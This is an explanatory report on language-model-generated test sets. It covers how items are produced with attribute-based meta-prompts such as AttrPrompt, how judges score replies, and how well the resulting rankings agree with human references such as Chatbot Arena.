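# Synthetic Test Sets Written by Language Models: Variety, Size and Attribute-Based Prompting

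## What is a synthetic test set, and what makes one good?

A synthetic test set is a collection of questions or tasks written wholly or mainly by a language model to test language models. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from very large amounts of text and produce new text in reply to an instruction, called a prompt. Developers and researchers compare models by giving them the same test and ranking them by score. People traditionally wrote these tests by hand, but models can now write them in minutes. There is a fair amount of evidence on whether the resulting scores deserve the same trust, and some of it is surprising. For example, the variety of the questions may matter more than their number.

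An *item* is one question or task in a test set, along with its answer if it has one. An item may be a request for the third angle of a triangle, stored with the answer, 37 degrees. It may also be a request for help in talking to a teacher about a child who bites classmates, which has no single right answer to store. The model that writes the items is the *generator*, and each model that takes the test is a *system under test*. When an item has a short stored answer, an ordinary program can compare it with the system's reply. Another language model, the *judge*, often scores long, open-ended replies. In the experiments in *Zero-shot Benchmarking* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025), the judge scores every reply on a six-point scale, and the average score decides a system's place in the ranking. One model can fill more than one role, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did by serving as both generator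 and judge in the paper's main experiments. A test set with a fixed scoring method is usually called a "benchmark".

### Why people began to have models write items

The plainest reason to have a model write a test set is money. Pombal and colleagues paid about $5 for an English set of 500 chat items. They put the cost of Arena-Hard-Auto, 500 difficult questions from real users, at $500, and the cost of GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions, at more than $100,000. These sums aren't directly comparable, because the $5 includes no expert's time. Having experts check the items adds back some of the expense. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), two specialists took 118 hours to verify model-written problems in machine learning and finance, or roughly 24 minutes per problem.

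Human-written test sets also become less useful over time. Many are on the public internet, where developers gather training text, so a model may have been trained on the questions before the test. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this contamination in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, and they apply the term to reworded copies as well as exact ones.

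Even without leaks, a fixed test can stop distinguishing between good models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a test set saturated when the top models score so close together, near the highest score yet reached, that sampling error could explain the differences. Of the 60 test sets they examined, 29 showed high or very high saturation. Older sets tended to be more saturated, and larger sets less so. Keeping the questions private made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 sets were private, so that result is weak. With a generator, users can produce a new set whenever the old one becomes saturated. The fully synthetic sets in the sample showed little saturation, but they were also young, so it is not yet known whether synthetic sets stay useful for longer.

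Many languages and tasks have no adequate test. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of Icelandic, describes three test sets that measure nearly the same grammatical phenomena and three question-answering sets that are all based on Wikipedia, one of which nobody had corrected by hand. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (Truong, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studies a much narrower case that no general-purpose test was going to cover, in which social workers in American public schools ask a chatbot for questions to put to teachers. The workers had written 16 example prompts in workshops, a useful start but too few to compare models precisely.

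### Four ways to produce an item

In the freest method, the generator receives little more than a description of the item it should write. Pombal and colleagues do this with a template whose blanks they fill at random for each item. Truong and colleagues give the generator a much fuller description, which the social workers helped draft. The method is appealing because it suits any task that someone can describe. Its weakness is that any stored answer reflects the generator's own knowledge, mistakes and habits.

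A supplied document gives a test item a basis outside the generator. *YourBench* (2025) presents a free tool that cuts documents into passages, gives a generator one passage with a summary of the whole document, and asks for a question, an answer and supporting quotations. A program then compares the quotations with the passage and drops items whose quotations do not match closely enough. This check can confirm that the quoted text is in the document, but not that the answer follows from it. Twenty annotators examined about 2,000 of the questions and judged about 85% of them clear, sensible and answerable from the source.

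Islam and colleagues work from textbooks and reverse the usual order of writing a question and then solving it. Their generator first builds a chain of solution steps from the concepts in a chapter, then writes a question that the chain answers. A second model checks each step, which is easier than solving the problem from scratch.

Other generators start from existing items and reword them, swap the numbers and names, or ask something related at another level of difficulty. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had a model make small edits to passages from a reading test. Such an edit might change a passage in which a fire spares a man's guitar so that the guitar burns too. This changes the answer to whether he could play it afterwards, and a system that gets both versions right has probably understood the sentence. Reworking old items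 keeps the new ones close to the skill being tested, but it also carries old errors forward. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) found mistakes from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, in later test sets that had borrowed from it.

A fixed program can also produce test items without a language model. Chen and colleagues survey examples such as GSM-Symbolic, which fills blanks in arithmetic questions with random values, and S3Eval, which generates random database tables and questions about what a random query would return. The program computes the answers, so they are correct as long as the program is. The drawback is that items can differ only where the program's rules allow. These are not synthetic test sets under the definition used here, but the literature often calls both kinds "synthetic", so a claim about "synthetic benchmarks"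 may concern either.

### The qualities a test set needs

In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026) judge generators by ten criteria, and Truong and colleagues judge test sets by four. The lists overlap, and apart from cost, most of the criteria concern correct answers, relevance, suitable difficulty, variety, coverage and agreement with a reference ranking.

*Label correctness* is the share of items whose stored answer is right. Islam and colleagues cite error rates of 5% for the human-written set GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions also written by people. For their own textbook-based sets, one specialist per field checked a random tenth of the items and found 3% wrong in machine learning and none in finance. This check is too limited for the gap between 3% and 5% to mean much, but it shows that careful generation can match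 the label correctness of human-written sets.

Wrong answers in a test set lower every score a little and can also hide a model's real failures. If five stored answers in a hundred are wrong, a model that scores 95 seems to have mastered the test, and readers blame its remaining failures on bad labels. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned up items from fifteen popular test sets and found that the leading models of the time still failed some elementary-school word problems.

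Relevance means that an item calls on the skill the test is supposed to measure. If a system can answer a reading question without the passage, the question tests memory. Truong and colleagues add realism, which means that real users would meet the situation and would describe it in that way. Their sample prompt from a social worker begins "today i saw a situation where a child", without a capital letter. A generator may well produce tidier prose by default, and a system that handles tidy prompts may still fail on untidy ones.

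The difficulty of a test set has to suit the systems under test, because an item that all of them get right, or all of them get wrong, doesn't help rank them. Land and Bikel set aside 1,685 of their roughly 21,000 items because every one of more than a hundred models gave the same answer. Harder sets are not always better, though, and Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) conclude in *BenchBench* that many sets look hard because they are faulty. They collected 16,669 model-written items, removed about 11% as broken (ambiguous, wrongly answered or in breach of instructions), and measured how well the rest separated strong systems from weak ones. When a generator wrote more broken items, its remaining items tended to separate systems less well (a correlation of −0.62).

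That correlation is based on six generators, and one of them, GPT-5 mini, scored best on both measures. Without it, the correlation recalculated from the published figures shrinks to about −0.15. The mechanism is still plausible, since ambiguous questions cause errors in strong and weak systems alike, but the correlation is weak evidence for it.

Difficulty may also have a ceiling. *Ask-E* (2026) argues that a generator has to produce both the question and the answer, so it can only test models weaker than itself. This is persuasive when the generator works unaided, but less so when it builds a question around a solution it already has, or reads from a document that the systems under test never see. Islam and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write their items and Claude Opus 4.6 to check them, and some of the finished items were still answered incorrectly by at least one of the two. Open-ended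 items may have no stored answer, and the limit is then the judge's ability to grade responses.

*Variety* is how much the items differ from one another. Researchers measure it in several ways, from word statistics to distances between numerical representations of meaning. *Coverage* is how much of the intended range of tasks the items reach. A mathematics test with fifty very different algebra questions has some variety but doesn't cover geometry. To measure coverage, Truong and colleagues list the kinds of situation the test should include, then calculate what share of them have at least a set number of items, with partial credit for those that have fewer. Islam and colleagues take their list from textbook chapters. Both measures depend on the list, and items outside it may cover something the experts forgot.

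### Why flaws harm a test more than training data

Language models write training data as well as tests, and much of the earlier research on generation was about training. Gill and colleagues say that imperfect synthetic data may improve a model in training but is unacceptable for benchmarking. One reason, according to Land and Bikel, is that the noise from a doubtful training example averages out over a great many others, whereas each stored answer in a test counts as the truth.

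However, random errors partly average out in test scores too. They make differences between systems harder to see, but don't favour any one system. Errors do serious damage when one system shares them. Suppose five of a test's 100 items have wrong stored answers. System A answers 96 items correctly, including those five, but scores 91 because the test marks those five wrong. System B answers only 90 correctly but makes the same five mistakes as the generator, so it scores 95 and ranks above A.

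Land and Bikel's method flagged some test items as mislabelled. On those items, one reward model (a model that scores answers by how much people would prefer them) matched the faulty labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel suspect that either its training data overlapped with the test sets or it was tuned towards those tests, but the responses alone don't show which.

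As Yuan and colleagues point out, anyone can judge synthetic training data by training a model on it and measuring how well the model does. A synthetic test set lacks this check because it is itself the tool for measuring how well models do. If it is flawed, only trouble in actual use or a comparison with a better measurement will later reveal the flaw.

### Agreement with a reference ranking

The better measurement is usually a *reference ranking*, an ordering of systems that people have reason to trust. Pombal and colleagues take theirs from Chatbot Arena, where the public asks questions and votes between two models' replies, and from WMT24, an annual translation competition in which professional translators assess the entries. Other studies compare a generated test with a human-written one. *YourBench* reports recreating seven subject sections of MMLU for under $15 in total, and the recreation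 ranked eight models exactly as the originals did. Agreement with another test is weaker evidence than agreement with human judgments, since both tests can miss the same thing. Zheng and colleagues in some cases use a consensus of the generated sets, which can show that the sets are consistent with each other but not that they are right.

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs of systems that the test set puts in the same order as the reference ranking. Suppose people rate four systems A, B, C and D at 1300, 1250, 1200 and 1150. A generated test gives them average marks of 5.2, 4.5, 4.9 and 4.6, which ranks them A, C, D, B. Four systems make six pairs.

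| Pair | Higher in the reference | Higher on the test | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | yes |
| A and C | A | A | yes |
| A and D | A | A | yes |
| B and C | B | C | no |
| B and D | B | D | no |
| C and D | C | C | yes |

Four of the six agree, which gives a pairwise accuracy of 4/6, or 0.67. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, so 0.67 is less impressive than it sounds. Kendall's tau, an older measure, subtracts the disagreeing pairs from the agreeing ones before dividing by the total: (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. When there are no ties the two carry the same information, because

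pairwise accuracy = (tau + 1)/2,

and here (0.33 + 1)/2 is again 0.67. With ties, some pairs neither agree nor disagree, and the simple formula no longer holds.

This measure weights every pair equally. In the example, a pair in the wrong order lowers the result by one sixth, whether people can hardly tell the two systems apart or see a wide gap between them. Each pair has less effect when there are more systems. With 22 systems there are 231 pairs, so one pair changes the result by less than half a percentage point, compared with about 17 points in the example.

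Two other measures are common. *Spearman correlation* compares the two lists of ranks and penalises one large displacement more than several small ones. In the example it is 0.4, because B has dropped two places. If the test had instead swapped A with B and C with D, pairwise accuracy would still be 0.67 but Spearman would be 0.6. *Pearson correlation* uses the scores themselves and measures how close they come to a straight line when plotted against each other. In the example it is 0.57. Both run from −1 to 1, as tau does, while pairwise accuracy runs from 0 to 1. A pairwise accuracy of 0.9 corresponds to a tau of 0.8 but has no fixed equivalent in Spearman or Pearson.

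## How do meta-prompts and attributes produce test items?

If a language model is given the same prompt for a news story a hundred times, many of the stories will be similar. Researchers studied this problem in training data before applying a remedy to test sets. In *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to write examples for training classifiers, which are programs that sort texts into categories. Their plain prompt named only a source to imitate and a category, such as a *New York Times* story about the federal budget. Of the news stories ChatGPT wrote, 68.01% were set in North America and 0.69% in Africa. Three sample stories about the federal budget all open in Washington, D.C.

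The percentages are estimates, because another classifier assigned the locations. It agreed with human labels on 82 of 100 stories, and many of its mistakes were on stories with no clear setting. But the human labels also leaned heavily towards North America, so the imbalance is real.

Real *New York Times* stories lean the same way, which is unsurprising for an American newspaper, and a lopsided set isn't necessarily bad. The plain request is a problem because nobody chooses the mix or can easily predict it. For example, the real tennis stories were set in North America more often than in Oceania, while ChatGPT's were set in Oceania more often.

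Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, helped little. When Yu and colleagues doubled it, the accuracy of a classifier trained on the news stories rose only from 76.0% to 76.6%. Using a more capable generator didn't solve the problem either. With plain requests, classifiers trained on ChatGPT's examples were worse on average than those trained on examples from text-curie-001, an older and smaller model.

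### How AttrPrompt varies the request

Yu and colleagues proposed AttrPrompt, which uses prompts that specify how the generated texts should differ. ChatGPT suggests attributes, and the researchers choose among them. For news, it suggested seven attributes, including sources and multimedia, and they kept subtopic, writing style, location and length.

ChatGPT also suggests most of the attribute values. It listed ten subtopics for each news category, along with five writing styles. The researchers added six continents and two length ranges, which gives 10 × 5 × 6 × 2 = 600 configurations per category.

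Some subtopics fit more than one category. ChatGPT proposed "effect of trade tariffs on manufacturing companies" for the category "economy", but a story on that subject could equally belong under "international business". A classifier trained on that story would learn from a doubtful label. To prevent this, the researchers have ChatGPT name the five categories most similar to the intended one and check whether each subtopic also fits any of them. They drop the subtopics that do.

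A program then draws a random configuration for each example, fills in the template and sends it to ChatGPT. The sample budget stories from this method are about a civic education agency in Germany, the central bank of Mexico and a regional development foundation in Japan.

To see whether the extra variety helped, Yu and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, on each set of examples and tested it on real texts. They used four sources with 23 to 50 categories each, and kept the number of training examples the same for every method. The table shows the percentage of real texts that BERT classified correctly.

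| Training examples | News | Amazon reviews | Reddit posts | StackExchange posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 75.5 | 57.3 | 53.5 | 42.9 |
| Attributes, without the filter | 80.4 | 61.7 | 61.2 | 45.9 |
| Attributes, with the filter | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.3 | 49.0 |
| Real texts | 83.8 | 82.2 | 84.2 | 67.6 |

The full method beat plain requests by 6 to 10 points, but variety doesn't account for all of the gain. On Amazon reviews and StackExchange posts, about half of the gain appeared only when the researchers added the filter, which removes ambiguous subtopics. On news and Reddit posts, the random attributes account for most of the gain. Real texts still worked better on every dataset, by 16 to 21 points on all but news.

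The benefit also depends on the task. Attributes added 0.3 points in a further experiment where the classifier only had to label film reviews as positive or negative, and 8.4 points on a news task with four categories.

On all four of the main tasks, AttrPrompt matched or beat plain requests at 5% of the ChatGPT cost. Its longer requests cost more per example, about 38% more for news, so the saving came from needing far fewer examples. Most of the plain examples evidently added little that the classifier hadn't already learned from the others.

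Yu and colleagues also compared varied attribute values with well-chosen ones. They held one attribute at a single value, drew the others at random, and generated 50 examples per category. Most of these restricted sets produced worse classifiers than fully random configurations did. They then combined the best-performing value of each attribute into one configuration. This did significantly worse than random draws, which suggests that a value that works well as one of several can be a poor choice as the only one.

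These results all concern training, and a test set needs variety for a different reason. Variety in training data helps a classifier recognise new budget stories, whereas variety in a test set keeps the scores from reflecting only a few kinds of task. The training results make it plausible that attributes help tests too, but can't establish it. Tests on actual rankings come later in this report.

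### From a random draw to a score

Pombal and colleagues apply the same idea to test items. In their meta-prompt for chat, they first instruct the generator to write a prompt for comparing language models. They then list the language and seven attributes, each with a slot for a value. Four guidelines follow: keep strictly to the values, leave room for varied responses, avoid anything specific to one model, and make the prompt thought-provoking.

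A program draws a value for each attribute. Here is one configuration that it could draw for the English set:

| Attribute | Example value |
|---|---|
| Topic | Sydney |
| Subtopic | Entertainment |
| Difficulty | Medium |
| Style | Rushed |
| Writer | Children |
| Writing proficiency | Low |
| Length | Medium |

This configuration might have produced one of the published items. At three in the morning, the writer asks "where is the most FUNNEST place in sydney to go RIGHT NOW". The place must be free and have candy, games and rollercoasters, and the writer needs an answer before their parents wake up. The paper prints the item without its configuration, so the match is a guess. The difficulty could equally have been "arguably impossible to answer", one of the five levels on the list, because a free rollercoaster would be hard to find at that hour.

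Other draws give very different items from the same template. Another published example, which reads like a business school assignment, is a question about how electric vehicles are disrupting carmakers' supply chains and which current technologies might be obsolete by 2030.

Following the meta-prompt, the generator writes both the item and a reference answer, with specified marker lines before and after each. A short program, the parser, finds these markers and extracts the text between them. Without this step, a stray remark such as "Here is your prompt" could end up in the test. Pombal and colleagues used this process with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to make 16 sets of 500 items each, or 8,000 in all. Four sets test chat, in English, Chinese, French and Korean. Another 11 test translation between particular pairs of languages, and the last consists of questions about images.

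The attributes change with the task. For translation, the meta-prompt has slots for the two languages, topic, subtopic, style and length, but none for difficulty or writer. The image set has no attributes. Its variety comes from the pictures. A program picks them at random from TextVQA, an existing collection, and the generator writes a question about each one. Varied source material can therefore replace an attribute list as a way to make requests differ.

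Once the systems under test have replied, the judge writes an explanation for each reply and then scores it from 1 ("inadequate") to 6 ("outstanding"). The criteria for chat are accuracy, comprehensiveness, clarity and relevance, plus supporting evidence and objectivity where they apply. The judge's instructions also state that a long reply is not necessarily a good one and that any reply in the wrong language scores 1.

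Many earlier methods had the judge compare two replies and pick the better one. With separate scores, anyone can add a new system to the ranking by scoring only that system's replies. But the judge has to apply the scale consistently without a second reply for comparison.

The published judge instructions for chat have slots only for the item and the reply. The judge doesn't receive the reference answer, so it has to rely on its own knowledge. It doesn't receive the configuration either, so if the configuration specified a child as the writer, the judge can infer this only from the item's wording.

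The Sydney item also shows how a random combination of attributes can change what an item tests. Pombal and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate the safety of every item on another six-point scale, and this one got a 2 ("risky") because a child seems to be planning to leave home at night. None of the listed attributes concerns safety, but the best reply probably tells the child to stay at home, and a judge looking for comprehensive coverage might mark that reply down for not naming a place. Such cases are rare, as only four of the 500 English items scored 3 or lower for safety. A single item can move a system's average by at most 0.01 points in a set of 500, but by up to 0.25 in a set of 20.

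### Where the 9,832,320 combinations come from

Pombal and colleagues state that their English chat attributes allow 9,832,320 combinations. Their lists contain 5 difficulties, 18 styles, 12 kinds of writer and 4 levels of writing proficiency. For length, the values "short", "medium" and "long" account for 74.8% of the items, which leaves 25.2% for a fourth value. Without topics, this gives

5 × 18 × 12 × 4 × 4 = 17,280 combinations.

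Dividing 9,832,320 by 17,280 gives exactly 569, which should be the number of topic and subtopic pairs. (With three lengths instead of four, the division would leave a remainder, which confirms that there are four.) The published lists agree. They contain 81 topics, of which 79 have seven subtopics and two have eight:

79 × 7 + 2 × 8 = 569.

Each subtopic belongs to a topic, so the program combines a topic only with its own subtopics. For example, it pairs London with "royal traditions" and renewable energy with "wind energy", but never London with "wind energy".

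The total is slightly too high because "modernism" appears twice under poetry. There are 568 different pairs and 9,815,040 different configurations. Many of the other pairs are closely related. "Smart home" is a subtopic of both consumer electronics and home and living, and "food & wine" appears under Madrid, Lisbon, Italy and Portugal.

The total is also a poor guide to a test of 500 items, which uses about one configuration in 20,000. In practice, a large total mainly makes exact repeats unlikely. If all configurations are equally likely, the chance that at least two of the 500 requests are identical is a little over 1%. AttrPrompt had only 600 configurations for each news category and generated roughly 350 stories per category, so some configurations must have come up more than once.

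With 500 draws, each difficulty should come up about 100 times, each style about 28 times and each topic about six times. Subtopics appear much less often. There are more topic-subtopic pairs than items, so by chance alone about two pairs in five should never come up. No English item was assigned vaccination programmes, tax reform or climate agreements, although all three are on the list. The shares are the same in all four languages, so the Chinese, French and Korean sets have the same gaps. To include every subtopic, a test writer can go through the list in order and draw only the other attributes at random.

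Random draws also can't produce what the lists leave out. Of the 81 topics, 25 are cities or countries, such as New York City and Portugal, and none is in Africa. Items on other topics may still be set there, but nothing in the lists makes that more likely. Attributes were meant to replace the generator's defaults with deliberate choices, but the topic list has a gap much like the one Yu and colleagues found in ChatGPT's news stories.

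Test designers also choose how often each value appears. Pombal and colleagues give the values of an attribute roughly equal shares, so 21.4% of the chat items are supposed to be "arguably impossible to answer" and 9.4% to come from children. Real chatbot users are unlikely to divide up this way. Equal shares are reasonable for spreading items widely, but a test meant to predict how well a system serves its actual users would need shares closer to theirs. A program can draw from unequal shares just as easily if someone knows what they should be.

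### When the generator doesn't follow the request

The generator may ignore part of a configuration. Yu and colleagues tested this for one attribute by reading 100 news stories from AttrPrompt and checking whether each was set on the requested continent. ChatGPT had followed the request in 96 of them. Given the sample size, the true rate is probably between 90% and 98%.

This is a good result, but location is an easy attribute because the generator only has to name a place, and a reader can easily check that it did. Even at a 96% success rate, failures accumulate over several attributes. If a generator follows each of seven requests 96% of the time, and its failures are independent, only about 75% of the items will match their whole configuration (0.96⁷ ≈ 0.75).

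Some configurations are hard to follow because their values conflict. Apart from linking subtopics to topics, the design that Pombal and colleagues describe does nothing to prevent such conflicts. Based on their published shares, about 13 of the 500 English items should combine a child as the writer with "virtuoso" writing proficiency, and about 14 should be long prompts in a concise or minimalist style. The generator has to drop one request or compromise, and the recorded configuration doesn't show which it did.

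Other values are ambiguous. The chat meta-prompt gives the writer as a label, such as "parents", without specifying whether the item should sound like a parent or be addressed to one. One published item begins "How can parents effectively balance protecting their children's privacy", which is a question about parents in a journalist's voice. It could have come from the topic "parenting & family" or from the generator misreading the writer label.

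Difficulty is even vaguer, because the meta-prompt doesn't define "hard" or "very hard" or specify who should find the item hard. One published French item is a request for a theoretical model that resolves three paradoxes of digital education at once, within the existing budget. A generator may write this when prompted for something nearly impossible, but adding conditions doesn't necessarily make a problem deep. A later section covers whether generators produce items of the requested difficulty.

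For these reasons, the published shares of each value describe the requests and not necessarily the items. How much this matters depends on how the test is used. A ranking based on the average over all items can tolerate a fair number of items that don't match the requested values, as long as the items still differ from one another. But the mismatches may not be random. When a generator ignores a requested value, it probably produces its typical output instead, so the set may be less varied than its configurations suggest.

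Wrong labels distort separate scores for each value more easily. Suppose a developer wants to know how a system handles very hard questions and averages its scores on the 91 English items labelled very hard. If a third of those items are really of medium difficulty, the average will probably overstate how well the system handles very hard questions, and the developer won't be able to see why from the label.

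The remedy is to label items by what they contain. A program can count words to check length. For attributes that require reading, people can label a sample, as they did for the news settings. Yu and colleagues also trained their location classifier on AttrPrompt's stories, using the requested continent as each story's label. Some labels will be wrong if ChatGPT didn't always follow the prompt, but a classifier can learn the general pattern despite a few errors. On a sample of those stories, their classifier agreed with the human labels 95% of the time. The same approach would be riskier for difficulty, because the requested labels may be wrong much more often.

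## Do generated test sets rank models as people do?

A generated test may still rank systems well even if some items don't match their configurations. To test this, Pombal and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate sets of 500 items and to judge up to 22 systems on them, then compared the resulting rankings with reference rankings based on human judgments.

For chat and image questions, the reference was Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two models before learning their names (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The table shows the pairwise accuracy of the generated tests and three alternatives.

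| Task | Pairs of systems | Generated test | Standard tests, average score | Standard tests, average rank | Arena's own questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English chat | 231 | 0.857 | 0.827 | 0.887 | 0.905 |
| Chinese chat | 231 | 0.836 | 0.827 | 0.853 | 0.900 |
| French chat | 66 | 0.848 | 0.758 | 0.727 | 0.833 |
| Korean chat | 78 | 0.846 | 0.795 | 0.821 | 0.923 |
| Images | 66 | 0.848 | 0.818 | 0.818 | – |

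The standard tests are sets that developers already use, such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA in English. The last column uses Arena-Hard-Auto, whose questions come from Arena users, with machine translations for the other three languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the replies to these questions in the same way, so only the questions differ.

For translation, the reference was human assessments from the WMT24 competition, with up to seven systems in each of 11 language pairs. The generated test ordered 113 of the 143 pairs of systems (79.0%) as the assessors did. Four specialised metrics, programs built to score translations, ordered 116 to 119 pairs correctly (81.1% to 83.2%), but they had the advantage of scoring translations of the same texts that the assessors had judged.

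### A small lead over standard tests

Pombal and colleagues conclude that their generated tests outperform standard ones, but this depends on how the standard tests are combined. The generated tests did better in all four languages when the standard tests were combined by averaging each system's scores. Pombal and colleagues also tried the Borda count, which averages each system's ranks instead, so a test with widely spread scores can't dominate. By this method, the generated tests did better in French and Korean but worse in English and Chinese.

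The differences are also small. In English, the generated test beat the averaged scores by seven pairs out of 231, and in Chinese by two. Moving one system up or down the ranking affects many pairs, so a single system's position could create or erase the whole lead. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, is second in the Arena's English ranking but ninth on the generated test, and this accounts for seven of the test's 33 wrongly ordered pairs.

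A single standard test, IFEval, did nearly as well, with an agreement of 0.848 in English. It checks whether replies follow precise instructions. MuSR, a set of synthetic reasoning puzzles, had the lowest agreement of the five English tests, at 0.697. So having a model write the items doesn't ensure agreement, and the generated chat test probably did well because its items resemble what Arena visitors ask.

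Arena's own questions resemble them even more closely, and beat the generated items by 11 pairs in English, 15 in Chinese and six in Korean, but did worse by one pair in French. Real questions therefore seem better when they are available, at least for predicting votes on the site they came from.

### The errors are mostly between similar systems

The 22 systems range from Llama 3.2 1B to models about 70 times as large, so many of the pairs are easy to order. According to the published ranks for English, the generated test correctly orders 93% of the pairs with one system from the upper half of the ranking and one from the lower half, but only 77% of the pairs within a half. For systems next to each other in the Arena's ranking, it gets 12 of 21 pairs right, which is hardly better than guessing.

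Some of these errors are unavoidable, because models ranked next to each other in the Arena may be so close that their order there is also uncertain. Still, a developer choosing between two similar models would learn little from this test, even though its overall agreement is 0.857.

Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B rank lower on the generated test than in the Arena in every language. Outside English, the largest drops are six places, for Llama 3 70B in French and for both models in Chinese. The judge's penalty for replies in the wrong language might explain some of these drops, but it can't explain the ones in English. There, either the voters value something that the judge's scores don't reflect or the items don't suit these models.

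### The judge matters more than the generator

Pombal and colleagues also tested all 49 pairings of seven models as generator and judge in each language. The table shows each model's average pairwise accuracy in English, recalculated from their results. The first column shows the model as generator, averaged over all judges, and the second shows it as judge, averaged over all generators.

| Model | As generator | As judge |
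|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.774 | 0.793 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.729 | 0.795 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.740 | 0.683 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.729 | 0.694 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.765 | 0.737 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.759 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.772 | 0.784 |

The generators differ by less than 5 points, while the judges differ by more than 11. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, writes usable items but judges poorly, perhaps because asking a good question is easier than recognising the better of two good answers.

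A bad generator can still produce a bad test. Average accuracy in Korean was 0.54 with Llama 3.3 70B as the generator and 0.80 to 0.82 with each of the other six generators. More demanding items may also need a more capable generator. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), five models wrote tests for conversational agents that have to follow a company's policies, and the more capable models tended to write better tests.

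Open models did nearly as well as Claude in English. Qwen2.5 72B as generator with Qwen2.5 32B as judge reached 0.831, five pairs below the all-Claude combination. Qwen judges often did better on items from Qwen generators. A later section covers the effects of using a related generator, judge and system under test.

Some combinations did far better than the main results. In French, Claude's items with Llama as judge reached 0.939, but this is the best of 49 results on only 66 pairs, so luck probably contributed. The best choice also varies by language. Qwen2.5 7B was the second-worst judge in English but the best in Chinese, with an average of 0.863. Pombal and colleagues could identify the best combinations only because they already had the human rankings, and someone building a test for a new task without such rankings wouldn't know which to use.

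### Retriever settings and answering models

Agreement also depends on what differs between the systems. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program called the retriever searches a document collection for relevant passages, and a language model uses them to answer questions. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) used four collections, two from Wikipedia and two from a software company's documentation. For each collection, it compared how systems ranked on 100 questions written by GPT-4o with how they ranked on 94 to 100 questions written by people.

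In one experiment, the researchers kept the same answering model and varied the retriever. It returned at most one, five or ten passages, or always the top ten, however poorly they matched. These four settings ranked in mostly the same order on generated questions as on human-written ones. Agreement between the two rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, averaged 0.84 when the researchers scored answers by BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases an answer shares with the stored one. It averaged 0.67 on two other measures of similarity to the stored answer.

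In the other experiment, they fixed the retriever and compared five answering models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model. The rankings often differed, and some values of tau were negative.

One likely reason is that more passages usually helped, whatever the kind of question, so almost any question that depends on the documents would show it. The answers also came from one model, so they were similar in style.

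Comparisons of answering models depend more on the questions. One human-written question, "How many state parks are there in Virginia?", has different answers for different years, which gives an advantage to models that handle ambiguity well. They gain no such advantage from a generated question that asks which award Ethan Peck won at a particular film festival in 2009. Similarity measures may also favour models that phrase answers as GPT-4o does, since GPT-4o wrote the stored answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rankings also disagreed on measures that ignore the stored answer.

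An important exception among the retriever results was context precision, which measures whether the retriever puts the most relevant passages first. Its average tau was only 0.08. GPT-4o wrote each question from a single document, and the top passage was usually enough to answer it, while the human-written questions often needed more than one. A developer who looked only at context precision on generated questions would see little reason to retrieve a second passage.

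The experiments are small, and with only four systems, a single swap in the ranking lowers tau from 1 to 0.67. A larger comparison supports the more favourable result for retrievers. *STCALIR* (2026) ranked 11 systems for searching Algerian legal texts, once with human relevance labels and once with partly synthetic ones, and tau between the rankings was 0.82 to 0.89.

### A perfect match with MMLU

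*YourBench* recreated MMLU with items based on a few Wikipedia pages per subject, and this version ranked all eight models in the same order as the original. The models ranged from Llama 2 7B to Qwen2.5 72B, so most were easy to tell apart.

Some were not. The models in second, third and fourth place are almost six points apart on the original test but only about half a point apart on the generated one. The standard error of each average, estimated from the published subject scores, is a little under one point. Another batch of questions could easily have changed their order. (These averages are recalculated from the subject scores. The printed averages don't match them and would put Qwen2.5 7B second instead of fourth.)

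Across all 56 combinations of model and subject in the same study, the Spearman correlation between original and generated scores is only 0.30, mainly because the subjects changed in difficulty. Seven of the eight models scored 80–92% on the original social science questions and 46–52% on the generated ones, while their virology scores rose. Within each subject, the order of the models still agrees well, with recalculated correlations between 0.81 and 0.98. The recreated test is therefore a reasonable guide to which models are better, but not to which subjects a model is weak in.

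Results with other human-written tests are mixed. Yuan and colleagues report high correlations, but Gill and colleagues found that the generated version of one reading test reversed a ranking.

### Tests on newer systems

Pombal and colleagues ranked chat systems from 2024 or earlier. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested 22 newer systems, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 750 real questions from Arena users. A judge, DeepSeek-V3, compared each system's replies with those of one fixed system, the anchor.

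Tau with the Arena's ranking ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 depending on the anchor, and averaged 0.48. That average corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 0.74, well below the 0.905 that the Arena's questions reached with the older systems. The judge and scoring method also differ, so the newer systems may not be the only cause. But the result shows that we can't call a figure such as 0.75 good or bad without knowing how well human-written questions rank the same systems.

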